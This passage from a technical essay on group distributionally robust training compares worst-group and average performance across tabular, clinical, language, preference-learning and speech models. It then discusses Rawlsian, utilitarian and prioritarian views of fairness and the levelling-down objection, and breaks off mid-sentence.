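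Narrower bands separate people better but leave fewer in each. If a model is wrong about 10 of 50 people, its measured error is 20 per cent, and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10 to 34 per cent. With 1,000 mistakes among 5,000 people, the interval runs from 18.9 to 21.1 per cent. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with a hundred times as many people it is about a tenth as wide.

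The highest measured group error tends to overstate the true error of the worst group, especially when groups are small. Suppose a model's true error is 20 per cent in each of four groups. With 50 test cases per group, the highest of the four measured errors will average about 26 per cent; with 5,000 per group, it will average 20.6. A developer could therefore see a gap of several points where none exists and start robust training to close it. Checking whether the training worked also takes a large sample. A test on two separate samples needs about 900 people in each to detect a fall in error from 20 to 15 per cent four times out of five. Testing the original and retrained models on the same people usually requires fewer.

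For rare outcomes, the precision of an estimate depends more on the number of events than on the number of people. The youngest age band at Stanford has 24,638 patients but only about 40 deaths in the test data, so the interval for its AUC is about three times as wide as the oldest band's. The supplement by Pfohl and colleagues lists 873 patients aged 18 to 30 in MIMIC-III, of whom 5.6 per cent died. A quarter of the data went to testing, so every method is judged on about 12 deaths in that group.

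### Adult with a shift in education

In some recent tests on tables, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy substantially. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) predicted whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000. They trained a small neural network on a sample with equal numbers of people at each level of education, then tested it on data with the natural mix of levels. Their six groups combine race (white, Black or other) with income (above $50,000 or not). The 47,621 people include only 555 Black people and 501 people of other races who earned more than $50,000.

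"Plain DRO" in the table allows small changes to every example, within a Wasserstein distance, and ignores the groups. The new method allows such changes separately within each group, then minimises the loss of the worst group. Adding the reported gap between groups to the worst-group accuracy gives the accuracy of the best-off group. All figures are in per cent:

| Method | Worst group | Best-off group | Average of the six groups |
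|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.2 | 99.7 | 54.7 |
| Plain DRO | 2.9 | 100.0 | 51.7 |
| Group DRO | 56.1 | 81.8 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO with changes within groups | 61.3 | 80.6 | 71.5 |

Plain DRO did worse than ERM for the worst group. Konti and colleagues explain that the large groups still dominate a single uncertainty set around the whole data set. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 48 points and lowered the best-off group's by 18. Average accuracy rose because the average gives every group equal weight, even though one group, white people on lower incomes, makes up 64 per cent of the data.

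The ERM network was a weak baseline, however. Its accuracy averaged only 54.7 per cent over the six groups, while answering "$50,000 or less" for everyone would average 50 per cent. If the network was right about nearly all the lower earners, it identified roughly a tenth of the higher earners. Gardner and colleagues' LightGBM model misclassified 12.6 per cent of people in the Adult data. About 24 per cent are higher earners, so even if all the misclassified people were higher earners, the model identified nearly half of that group. The comparison is rough because the LightGBM model trained on the natural mix of education, but a stronger ordinary model could probably have produced much of the improvement.

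In a second test, Konti and colleagues split people by education at half a standard deviation above the average level and varied the share above the cut-off from 10 to 90 per cent. The groups whose accuracy they measured stayed the same. Worst-group accuracy was 60 to 63 per cent for their method, about 40 to 45 for group DRO and below 10 for ERM. Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions, but a shift in education also changes who is in each group.

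### Patients with different tests

Patients can fall into different groups just because doctors ordered different tests for them. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) point out that a patient with fewer tests may have a high loss because the record contains too little information, and giving that patient more weight doesn't add any. They therefore train on excess loss, the regret described earlier, which is each group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. Their network has a separate first part for each combination of tests and a shared last part.

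They tested it on NHANES, a US health survey in which 17,005 adults completed different amounts of the assessment, and on Fed-Heart, a set of 920 heart patients from four hospitals that recorded different covariates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best group's figure again calculated from the gap:

| Model | NHANES, worst / best group | Fed-Heart, worst / best group |
|---|---|---|
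| Shared covariates only, ERM | 65.0 / 70.9 | 64.4 / 77.3 |
| Shared covariates only, group DRO | 66.5 / 72.3 | 65.9 / 77.3 |
| All covariates, a separate model for each group | 60.8 / 71.8 | 74.8 / 93.5 |
| All covariates, excess-loss training | 65.7 / 74.2 | 74.4 / 93.5 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points on both data sets without lowering best-group accuracy. On Fed-Heart, however, it raised the best group's loss from 0.479 to 0.509, while reducing the worst group's loss only from 0.628 to 0.619.

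Subtracting the achievable loss works only if the estimate of that loss is accurate. For a Swiss hospital in Fed-Heart with 123 patients, Konti and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable loss at 0.237, then subtracted a margin for sampling error, which left 0.027. This makes the hospital appear to have much more room for improvement than it probably does. In a version of the test where the hospitals had no covariates in common, excess-loss training had a higher worst-group excess loss than every other method tested, and Konti and colleagues name this unreliable estimate as a likely reason.

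### More minority data or a different objective

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ERM for a particular group may require more data on that group, or covariates that make its outcomes easier to predict. A stronger claim is that better data on the minority group helps more than any change to the training objective.

On Fed-Heart, using all the covariates each hospital had recorded raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 1.5 for group DRO, and raised the best group's accuracy by 16. But on NHANES, most of the useful information was probably in the shared questionnaire. There, separate models with all the covariates, each trained on fewer people, did worse for the worst group than ERM on the questionnaire alone.

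Duchi and Namkoong's test on typewritten digits most directly compares robust training with adding examples. Robust training helped about as much as adding two-thirds more typewritten images. Using ten times as many images helped far more, and robust training still lowered the error slightly on the larger set.

Adding minority examples still raises the majority's loss if the model cannot fit both groups. In the threshold simulation, adding roughly 700 people to the minority's 100 would make ERM choose the same coefficient as group DRO, with the same rise in the majority's loss. Giving the model the extra input described there avoids that rise without adding people.

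Collecting more examples can also be slow when the outcome is rare. Stanford's records contain about 170 deaths among patients aged 18 to 30, from encounters dating back to 1990. Doubling that number would take about 24,600 more patients of that age at the same death rate. Pooling records from several hospitals could supply them sooner, if the hospitals record the same things.

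## Speech and language models trained on unequal data

A language model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect model has a positive loss on new text. Large models train on most of their text only once or a few times, so, unlike the image networks, they cannot bring the loss to zero by memorising it. All languages, dialects and topics share one set of parameters and a limited number of training steps. In the autocomplete study, two dialects competed for both.

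Part of the conflict would remain in a model of any size. Suppose 90 per cent of texts are news and 10 per cent are reviews, and the two kinds always begin with different words. Before the first word, the model cannot know which kind is coming. If it gives reviews a probability w, its loss is higher than that of a model that knew by −ln w on each review and −ln(1 − w) on each news story:

| Probability given to a review | Method | Extra loss, news | Extra loss, reviews | Average |
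|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ERM | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Group DRO on the extra loss | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

This cost arises only once per text, because the opening words reveal what kind of text it is.

### Reviews and news

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used Yelp restaurant reviews and sentences from news stories to measure the trade-off. Their metric was perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

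A model trained on 500,000 review sentences had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding 4.5 million news sentences raised it to 43. The number of training steps stayed the same, so training used each review about a tenth as often. Adding less news, so that it made up 30 per cent of the data, helped slightly.

Applying CVaR to individual sentences gave a perplexity above 80, because the sentences with the highest losses were often garbled. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics automatically and applied CVaR to the topics' mean losses. They adjusted each topic's loss by subtracting the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before, which makes the method a rough form of minimax regret. Without this subtraction, training concentrated on news, because news is less predictable than reviews.

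Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the increase that the news had caused. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. The paper gives no overall perplexity for news, the majority group, but a plot of losses on single sentences shows that ERM does better on common news sentences. When all the training text was reviews, and protection was therefore unnecessary, setting α to 0.2 raised perplexity by 2 points compared with ERM.

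### Choosing the training mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used robust training to choose a language model's data instead of training the final model with it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using its excess loss on each source. This is its loss minus the reference model's, with negative differences on single tokens (words or parts of words) counted as zero.
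3. Average the sources' weights over that run, and train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

"DoReMi: Optimizing Data Mixtures Speeds Up Language Model Pretraining" tests its method on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, using small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The share of general web pages in the training data rose from 11 to 61 per cent, and the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5 to 0.4 per cent.

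The large model's loss fell on every source, and its average fell from 1.64 to 1.40. Even on preprints the loss fell from 1.64 to 1.38, and the smallest improvement, on medical papers, was from 1.60 to 1.46. Some caution is warranted because the original model's losses on the 22 sources all lie between 1.58 and 1.71, a surprisingly narrow range for material as different as computer code, court opinions and e-mail.

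Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text. They illustrate this with three sources that use the same three words. The first always uses the same word, the second uses the words with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third uses all three equally often. A model that starts by assuming equal probabilities is already right about the third source, so examples from it only add noise. With 500 examples in total, giving the third source's share to the other two reduces the expected squared error for every source. By their formula, it falls from 0.0027 to 0.0015 for the second source and from 0.0039 to zero for the third. But this model has separate parameters for each source, so the sources compete only for examples, not capacity.

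The reference model is essential. When Xie and colleagues left it out and chose the mixture by raw loss, a 280-million-parameter model did worse on all 22 sources, and its highest loss on any source rose from 2.39 to 2.66.

A lower loss on every source also did not guarantee higher accuracy on every task. With a data mixture chosen using models of 1 billion parameters, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering tasks rose from 20.0 to 22.4 per cent, but its accuracy on one of them, SQuADv2, fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent.

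### People who want different answers

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses that people choose. Developers then train the language model to increase its expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Unlike groups of text such as news and reviews, groups of people can want different answers to the same prompt.

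Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 90 per cent of people want A while 10 per cent want B. In the standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference between their rewards. Odds of nine to one imply a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of answering A are 9^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty:

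| Training | Majority gets its answer | Minority gets its answer | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, β = 1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| One reward model, β = 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 89% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training with a weak penalty nearly eliminates the minority's answer. Max-min training, which maximises the satisfaction of the less satisfied group, gives each answer half the time, and would do so even if the minority were 1 per cent. The majority's satisfaction falls by 40 to 49 points.

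The trade-off is smaller if a compromise exists. If a third answer satisfied 80 per cent of each group, max-min training without the penalty would lead the model to give that answer every time. If the prompt states the user's group, the model can give each group its own answer, so neither has to give anything up.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the objective as

maximise over π: the minimum over groups u of E[r_u] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

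where π is the language model, r_u is group u's reward, and the last term is the penalty for distance from the starting model π_ref. The method does not need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models and repeats.

A weakness of the objective is that the choice data show only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would not change its predicted choices, but it could change which group counts as worse off.

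Chakraborty and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 to simulate the people. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times the size of the other, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

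They then asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, first by the majority's preferences and then by the minority's:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
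| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Majority satisfaction was 0.5 to 2.4 points higher under max-min training than with a single reward model trained on groups at a ten-to-one ratio. But the max-min reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of people from each group, so a single reward model trained on equal groups is a fairer comparison. Compared with that model, max-min training raised satisfaction by 2 to 8 points for the second group and 1 to 2 for the first. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could not have detected a modest drop in majority satisfaction.

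In a smaller test, 80 per cent of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone, so the groups hardly disagreed.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO without a separate reward model:

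minimise over π: the maximum over groups g of the mean of −log σ(βh) in g

Here h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the response a person chose and away from the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. The loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, so the arbitrary constant in the rewards does not affect it. But a group whose choices are inconsistent has a high loss under any model, as in the tests with noisy outcomes.

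One study used a variant of robust training with a squared loss to train a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country, so the model could answer differently for each one. Robust training improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best and the worst. It gave more weight to two countries, probably Egypt and Japan, judging by the order in which the paper lists them. Japan had the most data of the five, so the worst-off group need not be the smallest. For each question, the training data treated a country's most common answer as correct, so the method did not protect people who disagreed with most of their compatriots.

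Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that max-min training can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a variant that balances worst-group and average performance. In some of their simulations, the robust version with the squared loss overfitted and had a higher worst-group reward error than the ordinary version.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems divides limited training time between easy and hard problems. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the model makes several attempts at each problem, four in the standard setting. The training signal from each attempt is its reward minus the mean reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If every attempt fails, all the signals are zero, so giving the problem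 more weight does not help the model learn to solve it.

This may be why the extra weight did not go to the hardest problems. The paper sorts problems into bins by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, which by the paper's definition hold problems the model solves 60 to 90 per cent of the time. However, a caption describes bin 0 as the solved problems, which would reverse the order.

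The paper's other method gives hard problems more attempts and easy problems fewer, keeping the average fixed. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, four attempts include at least one success 19 per cent of the time, and sixteen do so 56 per cent of the time.

The reweighting produced an average relative increase of about 9 to 13 per cent in the share of problems solved within eight attempts, and the change in attempts produced one of 9 to 11 per cent. A loss of reliability on easy problems would barely affect this measure. If the success rate of a single attempt fell from 99 to 80 per cent, the model would still solve the problem within eight attempts almost every time.

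### Languages in speech recognition

The trade-off is easier to see in speech recognition, because researchers report errors for each language. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual recognisers on five sets of six languages, with one hour of speech per language. They started from the pretrained speech models MMS and XLS-R.

Plain group DRO raised the average error in all 14 settings tested and the worst language's error in seven. Its weights depend on the training loss, which tends to be higher for longer recordings. In one set, the Spanish recordings were long, so Spanish got a large weight even though the model already recognised it well. For long periods, almost all the weight was on a single language.

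Their remedy compares batches with the same total length of audio and slows the growth of weights that are already large. At each update, it multiplies a language's weight q by exp(η · loss/(q + s)), where η is a step size and s a smoothing constant. If two languages' losses stayed at 2 and 1, plain group DRO would eventually give the first all the weight. With the modified update and s = 0.1, the weights would settle at 0.7 and 0.3.

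These are the percentages of characters that the models got wrong in the set that includes Japanese. They can exceed 100 because a model can insert extra characters:

| Language | MMS: ERM | MMS: group DRO | MMS: CTC-DRO | XLS-R: ERM | XLS-R: group DRO | XLS-R: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
| Hebrew | 30.2 | 32.6 | 39.2 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 38.6 |
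| Russian | 12.0 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| English | 11.1 | 27.0 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| Spanish | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| German | 5.4 | 27.6 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 29.1 | 5.7 |

With MMS, CTC-DRO lowered the error on Japanese by 32.5 points and raised it on each of the other five languages. The error on German doubled, and the largest increase was on Hebrew, which already had the second-highest error. Bartelds and colleagues write that their method does not significantly worsen performance on the best language, which fits the results on most of their sets but not this one.

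Across all five sets and both models, CTC-DRO raised a language's error in 34 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in 24. The typical rise was about 1 point, while the languages with the highest errors often improved by much more. With XLS-R, Cantonese error fell from 68.8 to 45.0 per cent, and error rose by no more than 1.7 points in any of the other five languages in its set.

Two of the sets had further recordings for most languages. Under ERM, adding them raised the error on Min Nan, a Chinese language with recordings from only one source, from 60.8 to 67.5 per cent with MMS and to 78.3 with XLS-R, much as the news sentences had made a model worse at reviews. On this larger version of the set, CTC-DRO with XLS-R lowered the error on all six languages. With MMS, it lowered the error on Mandarin by 13 points and on Min Nan by nearly 5, and raised it by no more than 0.4 points on any language.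 The extra data may therefore have limited how much CTC-DRO increased the error on languages the model already handled well.

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, controlled the weights with a penalty for straying from uniform. They were pretraining a speech model on unlabelled audio. The model learned to predict codes for hidden stretches of sound, and four random codebooks supplied four versions of the codes. The groups in their objective are these codebooks, not languages or speakers:

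maximum over weights z of { the sum of z_g · loss_g − λ · KL(z, uniform) }

For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(loss_g/λ). At λ = 1, losses of 3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58 give weights of 0.23, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.28. Without the penalty, the codebook with the highest loss gets all the weight.

After pretraining, they trained a separate recogniser for each language. The percentages of words wrong were:

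| Weights on the codebooks | English | Spanish | French | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.9 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| Robust, no penalty | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust, λ = 0.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Robust, λ = 1 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| Robust, λ = 1.5 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 18.4 |

With the penalty weight λ set to 1, every language improved, and Portuguese, which supplied 2 per cent of the audio, improved the most. Training without the penalty also hurt Portuguese the most. The objective did not favour Portuguese, and the languages no longer shared a model in the final stage, so the result does not measure a trade-off between languages. It does support moderate penalty weights over extreme ones.

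### Model size

A larger model has more room to fit every group, so one might expect the trade-off to disappear as models grow. Xie and colleagues' tests allow a partial check, because they repeated the whole procedure at four sizes, using models of the same size to choose the mixture. "New mixture" in the table means ordinary training on the proportions that group DRO chose:

| Parameters | ERM, average / highest loss | Group DRO, average / highest loss | Sources that improved, group DRO | Sources that improved, new mixture |
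|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 / 2.39 | 2.27 / 2.33 | 19 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| 510 million | 2.08 / 2.14 | 2.18 / 2.23 | 0 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| 760 million | 1.97 / 2.05 | 2.10 / 2.15 | 0 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 / 1.94 | 2.02 / 2.11 | 0 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

Under ERM, the gap between the highest loss and the average stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 at all four model sizes, and was 0.07 at 8 billion parameters. Larger models had lower loss on every kind of text, but the gap did not narrow. These are raw losses, so part of the gap comes from differences in how predictable the sources are, which no model can change.

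Training directly with group DRO worked less well for larger models. It lowered the average loss by 0.05 at 280 million parameters but raised it by 0.15 at 1 billion, and from 510 million upwards the highest loss on any source was also worse than under ERM. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is the optimiser, which multiplies the losses by weights instead of sampling the sources in new proportions. Training on the new mixture worked better, but at each of the three larger sizes, three to seven sources still did not improve.

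In the reinforcement-learning tests, reweighting improved results by 9.7 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, 13.1 per cent at 4 billion and 9.0 per cent at 8 billion, so the benefit of robust training did not fade steadily with size either. All these models are far smaller than the largest current ones, and none of the tests measures how much robust training harms majority-group performance at that scale.

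Making a model larger can remove only the part of the conflict that comes from limited capacity. In the example of news and reviews, the extra loss on the first word is the same whatever the model's size. A larger model also cannot give two people different answers to an identical prompt unless it has some information about who is asking.

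## Whether a lower worst-group error is fairer

In the speech tests, CTC-DRO cut the error on Japanese by more than a third and doubled the error on German. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much extra weight the worst-off should get, a question philosophers have long debated.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they would use the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome, and so would agree to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He called this the difference principle. Hashimoto and colleagues apply it directly, treating a model's accuracy as a resource to be shared. They also draw on Rawls's claim that such an arrangement is stable because minorities consent to it, which fits their concern with users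 who leave.

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) starts from the same thought experiment but reaches a different rule. He argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone should maximise their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of a model's users faces a risk of error equal to the model's average error. If every mistake does the same harm, Harsanyi's rule therefore favours ERM, while Rawls's favours group DRO.

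Harsanyi thought that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, someone in New York can take a dull local job or a much better one in Chicago, and maximin rules out Chicago because the plane there might crash. In another, there is enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets it, being worse off, but has less to gain. More generally, Harsanyi objected that the principle discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate, including in their health. Group DRO can make a choice similar to the antibiotic one when it concentrates on patients whose deaths no model can predict well.

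Rawls wrote in 1974 that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that a basic moral principle should not depend on how many people a decision affects. If Rawls is right about this limit, maximin may not apply to a single hospital's risk model.

In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities reflect an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one sum. Rawls left probabilities out because he wanted to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Measuring how much error robust training moves between groups cannot settle that disagreement.

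### Three models and four rules

Suppose 900 of 1,000 people belong to the majority and 100 to the minority, and a developer can choose among three models:

| Model | Majority's error | Minority's error | Mistakes (majority + minority) | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 45 + 40 = 85 | Lowest average |
| B | 10% | 28% | 90 + 28 = 118 | Lowest maximum; priority-weighted, with squared errors |
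| C | 30% | 30% | 270 + 30 = 300 | Equal errors |

Choosing model B over model A avoids 12 mistakes in the minority and adds 45 in the majority. A follower of Harsanyi counts the net increase of 33 mistakes as a loss, while a follower of Rawls accepts it because the worst-off group gains. Model C has a higher error than B for both groups, so only someone who puts equality above everything else would choose it.

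The priority view lies between the first two rules. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) begins with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The second child could get special treatment if the family moved to the city, but the first would flourish in a suburb and would gain more from living there than the second would from living in the city. On the priority view, helping people matters more the worse off they are. The second child's gain therefore counts for more than an equal gain to the first, but a large enough gain to the first can outweigh it. Under maximin, no gain to the first child can outweigh the second's, so long as the second remains worse off.

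One way to apply the priority view to error rates is to square them before averaging, so that a mistake counts for more in a group with a higher error rate. Model A then scores 0.0183, B 0.0168 and C 0.09, so B is best, with the lowest score. B beats A because each mistake it avoids in the minority counts about 4.5 times as much as each one it adds in the majority, and it adds only 3.75 majority mistakes for each minority mistake it avoids.

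The priority view and maximin lead to different choices when the majority loses more than the minority gains. Suppose the only alternative to A is a model that is wrong about 39 per cent of each group. Under maximin this model is better, since 39 is less than 40, although it makes only one fewer mistake in the minority and 306 more in the majority. If the errors are squared, A is better by a wide margin. Higher powers bring the rule closer to maximin, but the power would have to be about 91 to reverse this choice. The priority view does not specify the power, so its followers have to decide how much more the worse-off should count.

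### When maximin is wasteful

Maximin ranks models only by the error of the worst-off group. Suppose the minority's outcomes are so noisy that no model can get its error below 40 per cent. Two models that both reach 40 per cent for the minority then rank equally, even if one has an error of 5 per cent for the majority and the other has 40 per cent. If the majority is 90 per cent of the population, the second model makes 315 more mistakes per 1,000 people without reducing either group's error.

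*Minimax Pareto Fairness* removes this waste by considering only Pareto-efficient models, those for which no group's error can be lowered without raising another's. The lexical version of the difference principle, which Rawls also discussed, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off groups, then the third, and so on. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) breaks them by choosing the model with the lowest overall error. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, offers a similar rule and notes that ERM is sometimes already minimax optimal, so minimax training changes nothing in those cases.

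All these repairs select the model with 5 per cent error for the majority when there are two groups, but they can select different models when there are three. Suppose one group has 10 per cent of the population and an error of 40 per cent under every model. The other two groups have 80 and 10 per cent of the population. One model has an error of 10 per cent for the larger of these two groups and 20 per cent for the smaller, and another has errors of 5 and 30 per cent. Both models are efficient. The lexical rule selects the first because its second-highest error is 20 per cent, not 30. The overall-error rule selects the second because it gets 11 per cent of the population wrong instead of 14.

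Diana and colleagues build their repair into training. The developer sets a ceiling γ on every group's error and repeats two steps:

1. Fit the model that minimises the sum over groups of (p_k + λ_k) × error_k, where p_k is the group's share of the population and λ_k is an extra weight that starts at zero.
2. Raise λ_k for each group whose error is above γ, and lower it, though never below zero, for each group whose error is below γ.

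The final model picks at random among the models fitted during training. Every group's weight is always at least its own share, so the majority's error still matters after the minority's has reached its minimum. In plain group DRO, the weight on a better-off group can fall almost to zero.

A developer can also set the ceiling above the lowest achievable level. Diana and colleagues tried this on COMPAS by limiting the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. In the model with the lowest overall error, the worst group's rate was about 37 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent raised the overall error to 39 per cent, and lowering it to zero raised the overall error to 44 per cent. Strict maximin is useless for this kind of error because a model can always reach zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

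### Minimax error and equal error

The minimax model, which has the lowest possible worst-group error, never has a higher error for any group than an equal-error model of the same kind. If the equal-error model has error g for every group, the minimax model's worst-group error is at most g, so its error for every group is at most g.

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* concludes that a policymaker who requires equal error across groups should start from the minimax model and then worsen its performance for the better-off groups, because this gives the lowest error that all groups can share. When there are only two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the lowest worst-group error also has the smallest gap between groups. With three groups, another Pareto-efficient model can have a smaller gap than the minimax model even though its highest and lowest errors are both higher, as long as the third group's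 error is lower.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax error with equal error on real data. For hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season, equalizing the errors raised the error in autumn and winter to the level of the other seasons without lowering it in any season. On COMPAS, the minimax classifier's errors ranged from about 29.5 to 32.5 per cent across groups defined by race and sex. The equal-error method gave every group an error of 38 to 39 per cent, so even the worst-off group's error rose by about 6 points.

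The COMPAS comparison may overstate how much error increases when groups must have equal error rates. If the groups had not overlapped, a developer could have equalised their error rates at 32.5 per cent by adding mistakes for the groups with lower error. Some of the extra error may therefore come from the algorithm or from the limits of a linear classifier. Diana and colleagues also measured these errors on the training data.

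### The levelling-down objection

If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off without helping anyone is an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, and considered it a reason to prefer the priority view, which gives no value to the smaller gap. Moderate egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they reply that levelling down is always worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) answers that a moral theory also has to be plausible about what can make an outcome better in a single respect. Larry Temkin defends the egalitarians in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* by rejecting the assumption that an outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone.

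In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to methods that require equal rates across groups. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer can classify more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may still remain when further false alarms become unacceptable. A method that requires equal rates then closes the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, so the system misses more of their cancers without helping any Black patients.

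Levelling down happens because a requirement of equal rates doesn't specify what the rate should be, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change uncertain predictions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the better-off group's rate fell in both. On the Adult income data, they also closed the gap in positive predictions by raising only the women's rate. This left the men's predictions unchanged but lowered overall accuracy more than changing both groups' predictions did.

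They do not reject levelling down in every case. A college that cannot afford to fund every sport as generously as its most prestigious men's teams may have to cut those teams' budgets to fund the others. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, protested on behalf of same-sex couples by refusing to issue marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. Similarly, a developer could limit a model's accuracy for its largest group of customers until the model worked acceptably for everyone.

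Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications for equality rarely fit a classifier, because diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent a correct diagnosis for another. The case for equality is stronger when people compete for something limited. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) recommends emphasizing equality where no group is significantly worse off and mistakes harm each group about equally, or where the law requires similar outcomes.

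Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of equality. If the rate is accuracy, this is equivalent to Diana and colleagues' ceiling on error. Minimax training can find the lowest ceiling that all groups can meet, but someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. In the example with three models, a ceiling of 40 per cent allows A, while a ceiling of 30 per cent rules it out and leaves B as the most accurate choice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality as an aim but adds a baseline for each group that its outcomes may not fall below, which also prevents levelling down.

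### How far the objection applies to DRO

Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise levelling down, which is making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off. In the threshold simulation, the minority's loss could fall only if the majority's rose, so the majority's increase was not levelling down. As shown above, the group DRO objective can have the same value whether or not the better-off group has needless errors, but a higher error in that group never improves the objective in itself.

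A small change to the objective can create such a reward. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, let the weights on groups become negative. If a is the better-off group's loss, b the worse-off group's, and ρ the radius of their uncertainty set, the worst-case loss for two groups is

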